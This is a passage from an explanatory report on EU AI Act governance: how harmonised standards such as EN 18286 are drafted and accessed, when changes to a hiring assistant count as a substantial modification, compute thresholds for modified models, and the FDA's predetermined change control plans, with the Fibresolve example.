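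A notified body could refuse to accept agreement with labellers as evidence about emotions, even though it wouldn't have a better answer key. It has less to lose from refusing than a company that has spent two years building the product. This seems to be the best argument for outside assessment, and it matters most when the choice of test is open to dispute. It matters less for the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates, which is easy to define, so an authority could retest it with little effort after release. Testing whether the assistant can recognise a good salesperson is closer to the emotion case, because the "right answers" come largely from recruiters' past choices.

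The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other uses in Annex III without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough capable notified bodies. To judge how well internal control has worked, it will need to know how often self-assessed systems fail when someone else tests them. Authorities will have little chance to collect that evidence before December 2027.

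## Who writes AI standards, and can they keep pace with the technology?

Committees of experts write AI standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, was cited in the Official Journal nearly 41 months after the Commission requested it. A company that retrains its hiring assistant every quarter would have released 13 new versions in that time. Standards can't keep up with individual products, so the committees mostly write rules about how a company should work. These rules go out of date slowly, but they leave the company a lot to decide.

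### From proposal to citation

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which produced ISO/IEC 42001. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to do the drafting. The ISO/IEC Directives set out the steps:

1. A member proposes a new standard. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the members voting approve it and enough of them promise to send experts.
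2. A working group drafts the text and revises it until the members reach consensus, which means that no important group keeps up its opposition. It doesn't require unanimity.
3. In the enquiry, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on the draft.
4. If the comments lead to technical changes, the members vote again on the final text, and ISO and IEC publish it.

CEN and CENELEC set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It follows similar steps with European members, and the public can comment during the enquiry through a national standards body. The European Commission requests each harmonised standard, and later assesses the finished text and decides whether to cite it. In between, Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law but don't vote or draft, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

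The dates for EN 18286 come from Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and from Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act | |
| October 2024 | Members approve the project | 17 months |
| 30 October 2025 | The enquiry opens | 12 months |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes | 12 weeks |
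| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | Almost 6 months |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it | 3 months |

The longest wait came before the project officially began. Some of this delay was hard to avoid because the Commission made its request before the AI Act was final. But the Commission's Joint Research Centre also found that committee members struggled to agree on which projects to start and what to cover. A revision of EN 18286 might get through this stage faster, but the remaining stages would still take two years, long enough for eight quarterly retrainings.

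The European Commission renewed its request in June 2025. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for standards on ten subjects by 31 August, ten weeks later. EN 18286 was the first to reach enquiry, two months after that deadline.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports. Skipping that vote could save months, but members could no longer reject changes that the drafters made after the enquiry.

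### The companion standards

The standards that would help the hiring company judge the assistant itself, and not just the company's own procedures, are still drafts, as marked by the prefix "prEN".

| Draft | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Unpublished draft |
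| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Unpublished draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Unpublished draft |

The drafters finished a version of the risk management standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments from 10 May to 9 July. Germany's comment period, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran from 11 September to 11 November.

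EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in late April 2027, about seven months before the Act's rules for hiring systems apply. If we count from the start of the German comment period instead, the date would be late August. Either date would leave a small company little time to buy the standard, change its procedures and repeat its tests.

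CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard. The Commission's request expires less than seven weeks later, on 28 February.

If the standards are late or inadequate, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards did not satisfy the Act.

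### Method, result or process

A standard can prescribe a method as well as a process or a measurable result. For the hiring assistant's bias test, the three might look as follows.

| | Possible requirement | What an auditor can check | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Compare men's and women's shortlisting rates on a specified set of applications | Whether the company ran the test correctly, if necessary by repeating it | When the assistant starts using information that the test doesn't contain |
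| Result | Keep the gap within three percentage points | Whether a measurement is within the limit | When better systems make the limit too lax, or the assistant gets a new use |
| Process | Set a limit before testing, record the result and have a manager approve the release | Dates, records and approvals | Seldom, though the company's own test may |

A limit on the result is of little use without an agreed method of measuring it, because two laboratories could test the same system on different applicants and find different gaps. A method also needs a limit to determine whether a system passes, and New York's impact ratio has no legal minimum.

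Process requirements suit a fast-moving field because a rule such as "set a limit before testing" applies equally to software that scores CVs and to an agent that searches the web. Committees can also agree more easily that companies should have a limit than on what it should be. The draft on risk management takes this approach, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to DIN's project page for *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

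The Commission has pushed for more precision. In its request, it allows specifications based on technology, process or methodology, but asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems. The checklist they used calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Smith explains that, for the same reason, EN 18286 doesn't let providers select controls from a list, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows.

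The European Commission's checklist also states that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This works for a product like a kettle but is awkward for EN 18286, which is entirely about how a company organises its work. The Commission cited the standard anyway, presumably because Article 17 of the Act imposes the same kind of duty.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that a benchmarking institute could complement JTC 21's "procedure- and documentation-oriented standards" with more substantive ones. This division of labour seems sensible because the process standard could stay the same for years while the institute revised the test methods every few months. Limits on results would be harder to delegate, because someone would have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's results is acceptable.

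### Who takes part?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the drafting experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

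The Commission replied that drafting needs people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It holds no official figures, but it pointed to a survey of JTC 21's experts, begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because independents may include consultants, whose undisclosed clients were part of the complaint. The results are also on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or how they described themselves.

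Some groups outside industry have real influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21. They can comment on drafts, but only the national bodies can vote on them.

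Money limits what these groups can do. A large AI developer can assign an engineer to a committee for three years far more easily than a trade union can. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI, and gives ANEC €1.37 million. The European Commission considers that EU funding offsets most of their costs, but acknowledges that long projects and a shortage of expertise still make it hard for them to contribute.

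The complainant also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude any company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of people who know how those systems work. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but not to keep them secret. An engineer from a large developer could disclose their employer and keep drafting. However, the committee's code of conduct currently restricts participants from revealing who said what or whom they work for.

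### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies sell their texts. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the German edition of the draft on risk management, so even commenting on it can be expensive. When Smith wrote about the EN 18286 draft, a reader outside the process asked where the public could find it.

Charging for copies of an ordinary industry standard is a reasonable way to pay for writing it. Harmonised standards are different because they have legal effects. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that they form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court considered the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit groups copies of harmonised standards. It ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because people need to be able to find out what the law is.

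The ruling should therefore cover EN 18286, now that the Commission has cited it. Whether it also covers drafts is more contentious. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the ruling doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the bodies that take part, but say they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a newsletter and the open enquiry.

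The law is less settled than the Commission's answer implies. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. These documents matter most before a vote. Readers can't learn from the finished standard who argued for a stricter version or why it failed.

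Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless gave the complainant some support on secrecy, encouraging the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions.

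### Technical committees and fundamental rights

Critics also doubt that a technical committee should settle questions about rights. Engineers can test how hot a kettle's handle gets and agree on a safe temperature. But if JTC 21 allowed men's and women's shortlisting rates to differ by up to five percentage points, it would be deciding how much unequal treatment Europeans have to tolerate. If it left the number out, each provider would decide for itself, at least until a regulator or court intervened.

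In its defence, the European Commission says that the legislature sets the essential requirements and the committee only fills in technical details. The Commission checks the result, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object after the standard is cited. But the Commission also says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. That content can include a limit on bias, and setting such a limit is largely a political decision.

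The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for more independent and participatory oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the Commission to use common specifications to address safety and rights concerns that the standards don't cover. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) still see an important role for technical standards in encouraging good practice.

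The work could be divided so that JTC 21 specifies how to measure the gap and how many applicants a test needs, and a publicly accountable body sets the limit. One legal way to set the limit would be through common specifications, but the Commission may be reluctant to use them because any number it chose would offend someone, and a single number may not suit every job.

### Standards for agents

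Standards for agents are at a much earlier stage. Since 2022, SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has defined an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The definition would cover a robot vacuum cleaner as well as the hiring assistant, and it sets no requirements for an auditor to check.

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It began by gathering views on the security of agents and on how an agent should prove its identity and permissions. The initiative could eventually lead to a standard way for an employer's calendar to recognise the hiring assistant and check that it may book an interview. Drafting comes after this consultation, however, and EN 18286 was in drafting for a year before its enquiry opened.

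Singapore moved faster by publishing guidance instead of a standard. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and access in advance and deciding which actions need a person's approval. The hiring company could adopt both measures immediately. But the framework is voluntary, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

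## When does a change require a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The maker of the hiring assistant therefore has to decide every quarter whether its latest release is one. Even a change that reorders every shortlist may not count as a substantial modification if the company planned and assessed it in advance. The Act doesn't specify how precise the plan must be.

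### The definition

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification has to meet three conditions:

- Someone changes the AI system after it goes on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

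The change has to be to the system itself. If an employer opens an office abroad and starts to receive unfamiliar CVs, the rankings may get worse, but nobody has modified the assistant. The provider has to catch that problem through post-market monitoring. The definition doesn't specify who makes the change, so it can cover a supplier's replacement of the language model, even if the supplier tells no one.

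The word "affects" is harder to interpret. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, take it broadly to mean that the system stops complying. But a provider has to fix or withdraw such a system anyway, so on this reading a new assessment would add little.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, reads the word more widely. It includes changes that alter a system's risks by making it meet the requirements more or less fully. The Act's preamble, as given on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, is broader still. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A company that took this literally would have to reassess after most unplanned updates, including those that reduced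 bias.

The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, offers a sensible compromise. As CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if the first risk assessment didn't cover it, it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and the product needs extra safeguards as a result. Under this test, an update that cut the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates from 1.8 points to 0.5 and caused no other harm would not need a new assessment, but one that created a disadvantage for older applicants probably would.

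In a new assessment, according to the Blue Guide, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects the change doesn't affect. If the hiring company added a web search tool to its assistant, it would have to redo the bias tests and the list of people affected, but could probably keep its description of how the assistant books interviews.

The provider of the hiring assistant assesses its own system, so it also decides whether a change requires a new assessment. When a notified body has certified a system, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment.

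### The exemption for planned changes

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider pre-determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires the documentation to describe these changes in detail and to set out the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at the initial conformity assessment.

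The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An assistant that adjusts its weights after every click by a recruiter fits this description. An assistant that engineers retrain each quarter and then freeze may not fit it, but its provider can still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

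Read literally, that general exclusion is looser than the special rule. A provider could "foresee" that its supplier will one day replace the language model, even if the provider has tested no replacement. It would be odd if mentioning a change were enough to exempt it, so a careful provider would document planned retraining as thoroughly as it would continuous learning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can pre-determine the effects of learning in a strict sense. Deep learning generally offers no guarantee of how a model will adapt to new data before it has seen them. One solution would be to calculate in advance how much a given amount of further training could change a model's behaviour, but they know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will arrive soon.

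"Pre-determined" makes more sense if it means that the provider fixes the procedure and the limits in advance, for instance by committing in March to block the June release if the gap exceeds three points. If it meant predicting the outcome, the exemption would cover almost no modern learning system. Fixing the procedure and limits works well when there is a pause for testing between training and use. Without a pause, the provider has to rely on automatic checks to stop the learning in time.

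### Questions to ask about a change

A provider can turn these rules into a series of questions:

1. Has the system itself changed since the assessment? If only its surroundings have changed, this is a matter for monitoring.
2. Is the system high-risk? If it isn't, would the change give it a high-risk purpose? If so, it needs a first assessment.
3. Does the change alter the intended purpose, including the kinds of people and conditions that the provider assessed?
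4. Does the change affect compliance, for example by creating a new risk or making an existing one worse? If the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both no, no new assessment is needed.
5. Did the initial assessment cover this change, and does the technical documentation describe it? If not, the change is substantial.
6. Did the result stay within the limits in that description? If it did, the exemption applies. If it didn't, the change is outside the plan and the provider has to treat it as unplanned.

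The first question is easy to answer only if the company kept a record of what it assessed. Bristows, a law firm, recommends recording a baseline that includes the system's tools, permissions and memory, which matters most for agents. Logs can also help. CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification.

The questions work badly for systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply. These systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, which according to the Act's preamble is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But they never had an initial conformity assessment in which the change could have been foreseen. On a strict reading, even a long-planned retraining would therefore bring an old hiring tool under the rules if it affected compliance.

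### What EN 18286 requires

The October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286, by CEN/CLC JTC 21, required providers to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. Providers had to address any risk they had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment. They also had to validate modifications before release, even those that were not substantial, so the hiring company would have had to test the June retraining even if it called the change routine.

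The draft was softer on pre-determined changes. Under clause 9.3.4, providers "can" document them, and the documentation can include

- a description of the changes and their expected effect on performance,
- a way to tell versions apart,
- a step-by-step procedure, with the data, test methods and numerical limits, and
- an impact assessment that covers new risks and the cumulative effect of all the planned changes.

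The list is useful, but "can" expresses only a possibility in such standards. A provider that skipped the documentation could have conformed to the draft and still lost the exemption in Article 43(4), which depends on that documentation. The draft was also inconsistent, because clause 9.3.2 stated that the technical documentation "shall reflect all versions of the product, including pre-determined changes".

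The published standard covers continuous learning in clause 8.8 and modifications in clause 9.4, and reportedly requires documentation of pre-determined changes. *EN 18286*, a webinar by the British standards body BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), classes clause 9.4 as part of a "regulatory core" that has little content for providers of systems that aren't high-risk. This makes sense for a clause on modifications, because those providers have no earlier conformity assessment to compare a change with.

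The free preview with CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the enquiry draft, not the final text, so a company can't rely on it to check the wording. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, sells the final version for €32.24, much less than the German edition of the risk management draft costs.

### Four changes to a hiring tool

CERRE applies the rules to a hiring tool much like the assistant. A retailer buys the tool from a vendor that has assessed it for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them.

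CERRE also describes four milder changes and leaves the answers open. The questions above suggest the following.

| Change | Does it alter the purpose or affect compliance? | Did the first assessment cover it? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | Yes, the vendor assessed entry-level shop jobs only | No | Probably |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications | Perhaps, because results may shift between demographic groups | Only if the vendor planned for it | Not if the results stay within the planned limits |
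| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Perhaps | It should have, since the vendor supplied the settings | Not within the range the vendor assessed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, and accuracy changes significantly | Yes | Probably not in enough detail | Usually |

Extending the tool to more jobs is a less clear-cut case than it appears in the table. The retailer could argue that the purpose was always to rank job applicants, and CERRE notes that the Act sets no threshold for expansion within one listed use. However, the legal definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. Results from testing the tool on applicants for checkout work are poor evidence of how well it ranks accountants, although they may be good enough for shelf stackers.

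Changing the cut-off seems harmless because the code, data and model stay the same. But suppose the tool starts from the hiring assistant's March results, with 20% of men and 18.2% of women on the shortlist. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, the women's average is about 0.066 standard deviations lower. Lowering the cut-off until half the men pass would let through

1 − Φ(0.066) ≈ 47.4%

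of the women, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The gap would grow from 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points, while the impact ratio would improve from 0.91 to 0.95. Whether the change made the bias worse depends on which measure the vendor chose. The vendor should therefore test the range of settings it offers, or lock those it hasn't tested.

Replacing the language model is the hardest case. A vendor's plan could reasonably cover a supplier's minor fixes, but a new generation of model should normally have a new assessment. Passing the vendor's existing tests would not normally be enough, because the first assessment also relied on what the vendor knew about the original model's design, training and weaknesses, and the vendor chose its tests with those in mind. The résumé-screening study gives good reason for caution, since it found that the direction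 of bias reversed between model generations.

A vendor may also want to try a new version on some real applicants before releasing it to everyone. CERRE points out that this could count either as development or as use of a modified system, and that in the second case the rules on substantial modification may already apply. The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. An applicant whom the trial version rejects loses an interview whatever the company calls the trial, so treating it as ordinary development would be hard to justify.

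### Who becomes the provider?

The retailer makes the first three changes in the table. If any of them is substantial and the system remains high-risk, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of the modified system. The retailer then takes on all of a provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment. The vendor stops being the provider of that system but still has to help the retailer comply.

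A retailer could acquire these duties just by moving a slider in a settings menu. The vendor might never find out, because the Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell it about the modification, according to CERRE. A contract could require notice of changes. The software could also block settings outside the assessed range, which is safer than relying on people to remember the contract.

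A vendor that replaces the language model in its system remains the provider and has to do any new assessment itself. The same applies if the model's supplier replaces it without asking the vendor. The vendor may then be selling a substantially modified system without having chosen to change it, so it needs advance notice from the supplier or a fixed version of the model.

General-purpose assistants have no assessed baseline, so the test is whether a company has given one a high-risk purpose. A supplier that clearly rules out such uses is exempt from the duty to help the new provider. But CERRE notes that the Act's separate duties for component suppliers contain no such exemption, so a supplier that forbids use in recruitment might still have to help when its assistant becomes part of a recruiting tool.

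### How broad can the first assessment be?

Planned changes do not require a new assessment, so a provider benefits from planning for many of them. If a vendor assesses its tool for shop, office and warehouse jobs, its customers can extend it to any of these without a new assessment. Assessing it for only one kind of job saves the vendor money at first, but whoever makes the next change has to pay for a new assessment. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice about how to distribute the burden.

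Properly assessing a system for a broad purpose takes a lot of data. If the hiring company needs about 8,200 applicants of each sex to test its three-point limit once, it needs about 41,000 of each (5 × 8,200) to test it separately for five kinds of job. There is a risk that a provider will claim the broad purpose but test only the narrow one.

The planned changes can be vague too. Suppose the technical documentation states that the company "will retrain the model periodically to maintain or improve performance". No release could clearly fall outside this plan, so it pre-determines nothing. A better plan might commit the company to

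- retrain only the ranking component, each quarter, on the last 12 months of applications for office and sales jobs,
- test each version on a fixed set of applications and on a fresh sample,
- block the release if the gap between men and women exceeds three points in either direction, or if accuracy falls below a stated figure, and
- keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails in use.

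An outsider with this plan and the June release could work out whether the release complied. That seems a fair minimum requirement for any pre-determined change, although neither Article 43(4) nor Annex IV states it in those terms. The plan should not be too detailed for engineers to fix an unexpected fault while still following it. It can specify results more tightly than methods, as long as the tests cover the risks that the methods might create.

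The limits also have to measure change from the version that the company originally assessed. Suppose the plan bans only releases that widen the gap by more than half a point over the previous one. Four quarterly releases that each widen it by 0.4 points would all pass, but the gap would grow from 1.8 to 3.4 points. The March test had a standard error of 1.2 points, so the company might not detect the individual increases.

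CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic checks, as a backstop, on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. It warns that these checks would add to companies' work, and argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers, and companies that update often would benefit from that position. The argument is still sound, because a provider that fears a new assessment may put off improvements. A yearly comparison with the assessed version would be a small burden in return for exempting the releases in between. It could also catch changes that the plan set no limit for, such as a growing disadvantage for older applicants.

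Average results can also hide changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing two versions of a model by either their overall capabilities or their answers to individual test items. Two versions of the hiring assistant could be equally accurate and shortlist the same share of men and women, yet choose largely different people. Comparing individual answers would reveal this, but not whether the difference was acceptable. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that threshold to policymakers.

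### Modified general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind the hiring assistant. A company that modifies one becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The company's duties as a model provider then cover only the modification.

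The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as an indicator. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reports that the threshold is one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose the hiring company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 200,000 applications of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and goes through them three times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this needs

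6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. The hiring company would have to do over 8,000 times as much training to reach that threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the Commission set the threshold relatively high and expects few modifiers to become model providers.

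Computing power is easy to measure, but it's only a rough guide to changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues call for experiments on how well measures such as computing power and the amount of data predict changes in behaviour. A small amount of training on one employer's past decisions could noticeably change which candidates the assistant prefers. The company could therefore fall far below the compute threshold for becoming a model provider and still have made a substantial modification to its hiring system.

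### The missing guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE described them as forthcoming. They had apparently not appeared by early December, a year before the rules for hiring systems start to apply.

CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and don't require a new assessment, with worked examples that engineers can use. It recommends learning from the EU's guidance on software changes in medical devices and from draft guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, the test is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. The AI Act needs a similar method for a wider range of harms, including discrimination.

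Until the Commission publishes its guidelines, two vendors could make the same change to the same kind of hiring tool and disagree in good faith about whether it requires a new assessment. The vendor that decided against one would save money, and would not find out whether an authority agreed unless the authority asked to see its reasoning.

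## How are medical devices and vehicles approved when they keep changing?

In the United States, a medical device maker can get future updates approved along with the device if it describes them in advance and commits to the tests each one must pass. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs approval for each type of vehicle and a certificate for how it manages software updates. Both schemes depend on products with a narrow purpose, tests that experts largely accept, and an authority that can stop sales. These conditions mostly don't hold for general-purpose AI models.

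### The case against freezing an algorithm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. Manufacturers had to apply again to make a significant change. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, questioned whether this suits machine learning. Drugs rarely raise the problem, because a pill's formula stays the same from year to year. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans could improve as it learns from more scans, but not if it is locked.

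Locking a program also provides less safety than it seems to, because drift can raise the program's error rate without any update, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, warn that new types of data and small, often unnoticed updates "can cause large and costly mistakes".

One proposal is for regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on planning for future changes. This makes sense for changes in a device's surroundings, which nobody can schedule. It is less convincing for updates, because a manufacturer can test an update before any patient depends on it, while monitoring can reveal a bad update only after it has misread some scans.

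Locking an algorithm after approval stops manufacturers from changing it for purely commercial reasons. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that manufacturers have sometimes changed products to, for example, extend a patent or make it harder for competitors to compare against a stable benchmark. A scheme that allows updates therefore needs a way to check that they don't make patients worse off.

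### FDA's change plans

FDA proposed such a scheme in April 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain, and FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. The plan has three parts:

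- The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make them, whether a person or the software will put them into effect, and whether every device will get the same change or each hospital its own.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks set in advance. The manufacturer may not release a version that fails, though it may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.
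- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that passes the plan's tests can go straight into use. If the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't add this claim without a new application, because the plan contains no tests for it.

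A significant change outside the plan usually requires a new application too. A manufacturer that goes ahead without one is selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which FDA can have seized. Changing the plan also generally requires FDA's agreement, so a manufacturer can't loosen its pass mark after a disappointing test the way the hiring company could under ISO/IEC 42001.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats FDA's plans as the most developed reference point for the AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes. The main difference is that FDA reviewers read the plan and can reject it, whereas the hiring assistant's provider would approve its own plan.

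### Fibresolve

Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans and suggests whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the result as one piece of evidence in a wider diagnosis. Doctors use Fibresolve before deciding on invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy.

FDA authorised the original version of Imvaria's device in 2024. Imvaria applied to add a change plan on 30 June 2025, according to FDA's database, and FDA cleared it on 7 November, 130 days later (FDA, 2025). If every update needed a review that long, Imvaria couldn't release one each quarter.

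The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs other than images, such as age, sex and lung-function tests. For each change, Imvaria must compare the new version with the previous one and repeat the kinds of statistical assessment it used for the original device. In its public summary, FDA says each of these changes could make the software less accurate or make it work less well on other patients. The summary doesn't include numerical limits, so a doctor who reads it can't tell how much accuracy the software could lose under the plan.

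A study of the first update shows the limits. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also uses age, sex and a breathing test, and falls back on the original model if any of these is missing. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
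|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF whom it correctly classified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions gave the same answer for 290 patients, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But the plan only required evidence that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed comfortably.

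The 10-point margin amounts to about eight of the 83 patients with IPF. But an updated version also has to meet the original device's fixed targets, including a sensitivity significantly above 30%. At the usual 5% level, a version tested on these 83 patients would have to identify at least 33 of them, only one fewer than version 1 did, so the fixed target is much stricter than the margin in this case.

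Reusing the same patients is a weakness. If Imvaria tests many versions on them, it will gradually learn which designs happen to suit this group, even if it never trains on their scans. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not an independent validation.

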